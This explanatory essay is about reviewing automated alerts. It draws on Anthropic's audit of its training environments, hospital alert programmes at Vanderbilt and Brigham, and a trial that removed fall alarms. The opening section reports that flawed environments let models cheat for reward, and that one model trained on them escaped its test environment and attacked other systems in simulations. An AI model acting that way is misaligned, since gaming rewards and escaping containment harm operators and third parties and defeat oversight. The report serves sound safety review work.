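When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that people had been dismissing correct alerts. In these environments, a model practises tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. A flawed environment may let the model earn the reward by cheating, or may contain a task that is impossible to solve honestly. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person decided whether each flag was right. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them.

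In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from rewards that a model could cheat to broken tasks. It put these environments back only after they had been fixed. Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, though it doesn't say how many, and that this kept flawed environments in training for longer.

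Wrongly dismissing an alert can have serious consequences. As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its task. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins during its security tests.

An ordinary review of how often alerts led to action could have made things worse, because it would have counted each wrongly dismissed alert as a false alarm. The monitor would have looked less precise than it was, and someone might reasonably have made it less sensitive in response. Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and expects to work with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise.

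The company hasn't published the new criteria. The example company could sensibly require reviewers who dismiss an alert to name a fact they checked, such as "this database is on the current list of test copies", rather than just say "looks fine". This would add perhaps a minute to each dismissal and give the second reader something to verify.

### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a large teaching hospital, ran one of the better-documented programmes for reviewing alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reported that the hospital's record system had 419 kinds of alert, which fired 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5% of these weekly alerts. Most appeared in the record without interrupting the user, but 42,982 a week did interrupt, and staff accepted 9.1% of those.

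The hospital asked doctors, nurses and pharmacists to volunteer as "Clickbusters". To help them choose which alerts to review, the organisers gave each group of related alerts a burden score: its total firings plus ten times the number of interruptions staff had overridden. The flu vaccination alerts, for example, fired 39,740 times and staff overrode 6,681 interruptions, for a score of 106,550. The weight of ten ranks alerts that interrupt work far above those that staff can ignore.

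Each volunteer followed ten steps. They reviewed the alert's logic, acceptance figures, history and a random sample of its firings, and often wrote to the people who received it most. They checked the medical evidence and discussed possible changes with the departments affected before anyone altered or tested the alert. According to VUMC (2022), the programme's sponsors then ruled on each recommendation or sent it to a clinical committee.

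Over two rounds of about three months each in 2020, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They kept 32 as they were, changed 42 and turned off 10. Alerts then fired 71,227 fewer times a week, a drop of about 15%. The pandemic had changed how often many alerts fired, so McCoy and colleagues used the alerts nobody had modified as a comparison. If those fired 20% less, for instance, the researchers counted only 80% of the drop in the modified ones. VUMC describes all 71,227 as interruptive alerts, which can't be right, since the hospital started with only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week.

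One alert, an unnecessary reminder about managing chronic illness, accounted for 40,813 of the firings removed, more than half the total. The volunteer who removed it was a primary care doctor without the hospital's certificate in building alerts. Technical staff could have seen from the counts that the alert fired constantly, but having somebody who knew from daily work that it was useless probably helped.

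The programme was a competition with trophies and gift cards, including a prize for the most clicks removed. Volunteers could earn 4 points for analysing an alert and up to 11 more for designing, building and evaluating a change, all multiplied by the alert's burden and complexity. They presumably earned far less for concluding that an alert was fine than for changing it, which is a questionable incentive when the alert protects patients. However, they still left 38% of the alerts unchanged, and they couldn't approve their own changes.

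Under step ten, volunteers should monitor the altered alert and any related measures of care. But McCoy and colleagues report only how often alerts fired, not any effects on patients' health. The programme clearly reduced the number of alerts, and nobody has shown whether it did any harm.

### Checking for harm before retiring a rule

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, did test for harm. These alarms sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. The researchers randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to use fewer alarms or none, and staggered the start dates so that each ward could also serve as a comparison.

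Before the trial, managers and clinicians from the hospitals voted that the alarms would have to prevent 2 falls per 1,000 days of bed use to justify their cost and the sleep they disturb. The researchers checked every month whether falls had risen beyond that limit, and would have stopped the trial if they had.

On wards that used fewer alarms, the data ruled out an increase of more than 2.00 falls, which only just met the standard. On wards told to stop using alarms completely, the data ruled out only an increase of more than 3.68 falls, so the effect of removing every alarm remains uncertain. Staff on those wards could still use an alarm if they judged it essential, and the wards reached zero alarms in only 29 of 45 monthly observations. The best estimates were small, at 0.22 and 0.90 extra falls, so someone making a simple before-and-after comparison might well have concluded that both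 changes were safe.

The example company can copy the main idea with little effort. Before it retires the slow-run rule, it can decide how many missed problems would be too many. It can then run the rule silently for three months, recording alerts without showing them to anyone, and compare that record with the faults that users report. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports that hospitals already use a silent mode like this to test new alerts.

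Their study also shows how a monthly review can fail. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a team meets every month to discuss alerts with an acceptance rate of about 1% or less. It retires at most two a month, out of thousands, and at that rate retiring 1,000 would take more than 40 years. The team has little time for the work and must take each alert back to the committee that approved it, which is often the group that requested it. Committees worry more about missing a problem than about unnecessary interruptions. The study is based on interviews with 22 people at one hospital, but the pattern is probably familiar in most large organisations.

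A company can avoid some of this by requiring a rule's owner to justify keeping it, rather than requiring the review team to prove it useless. For rules about grave harm, the same reason can stand from one review to the next. The owner shouldn't be able to veto a rule's removal, and the reviewer who reads its alerts shouldn't decide alone, since removing it would reduce their work. Khan and Schnipper also warn that acceptance rates aren't enough to judge an alert, and recommend measuring its effect on patients and on clinicians' work.

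### Repairing the three defects

As the last step of its review, the example company reports the three defects to people who can fix them. The monitor's maintainer adds the new database names to the rule, the search tool's owner makes valid queries work again, and an administrator renews the password for the file share. These fixes stop the 300 false alerts a day, reducing the monitor's daily total from 516 to 216. Since 18 of those alerts are still real, precision rises from 3.5% to 8.3% before any filter runs.

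The reviewer saves little time, because grouping had already reduced those 300 alerts to three items a week. The main benefit is that the alert about the deleted customer database now appears on its own, and "production data deleted" can join the short list of alerts that go straight to a person. The reviewer gets 29 items a day instead of 31, and 15 of them are real instead of 14.

Two of the repairs also save the agents unnecessary searches and retries. The filters are still needed, because 198 of the remaining 216 alerts are false. The password will expire again, so the administrator should set a reminder to renew it, or the company will get 50 extra alerts a day again.
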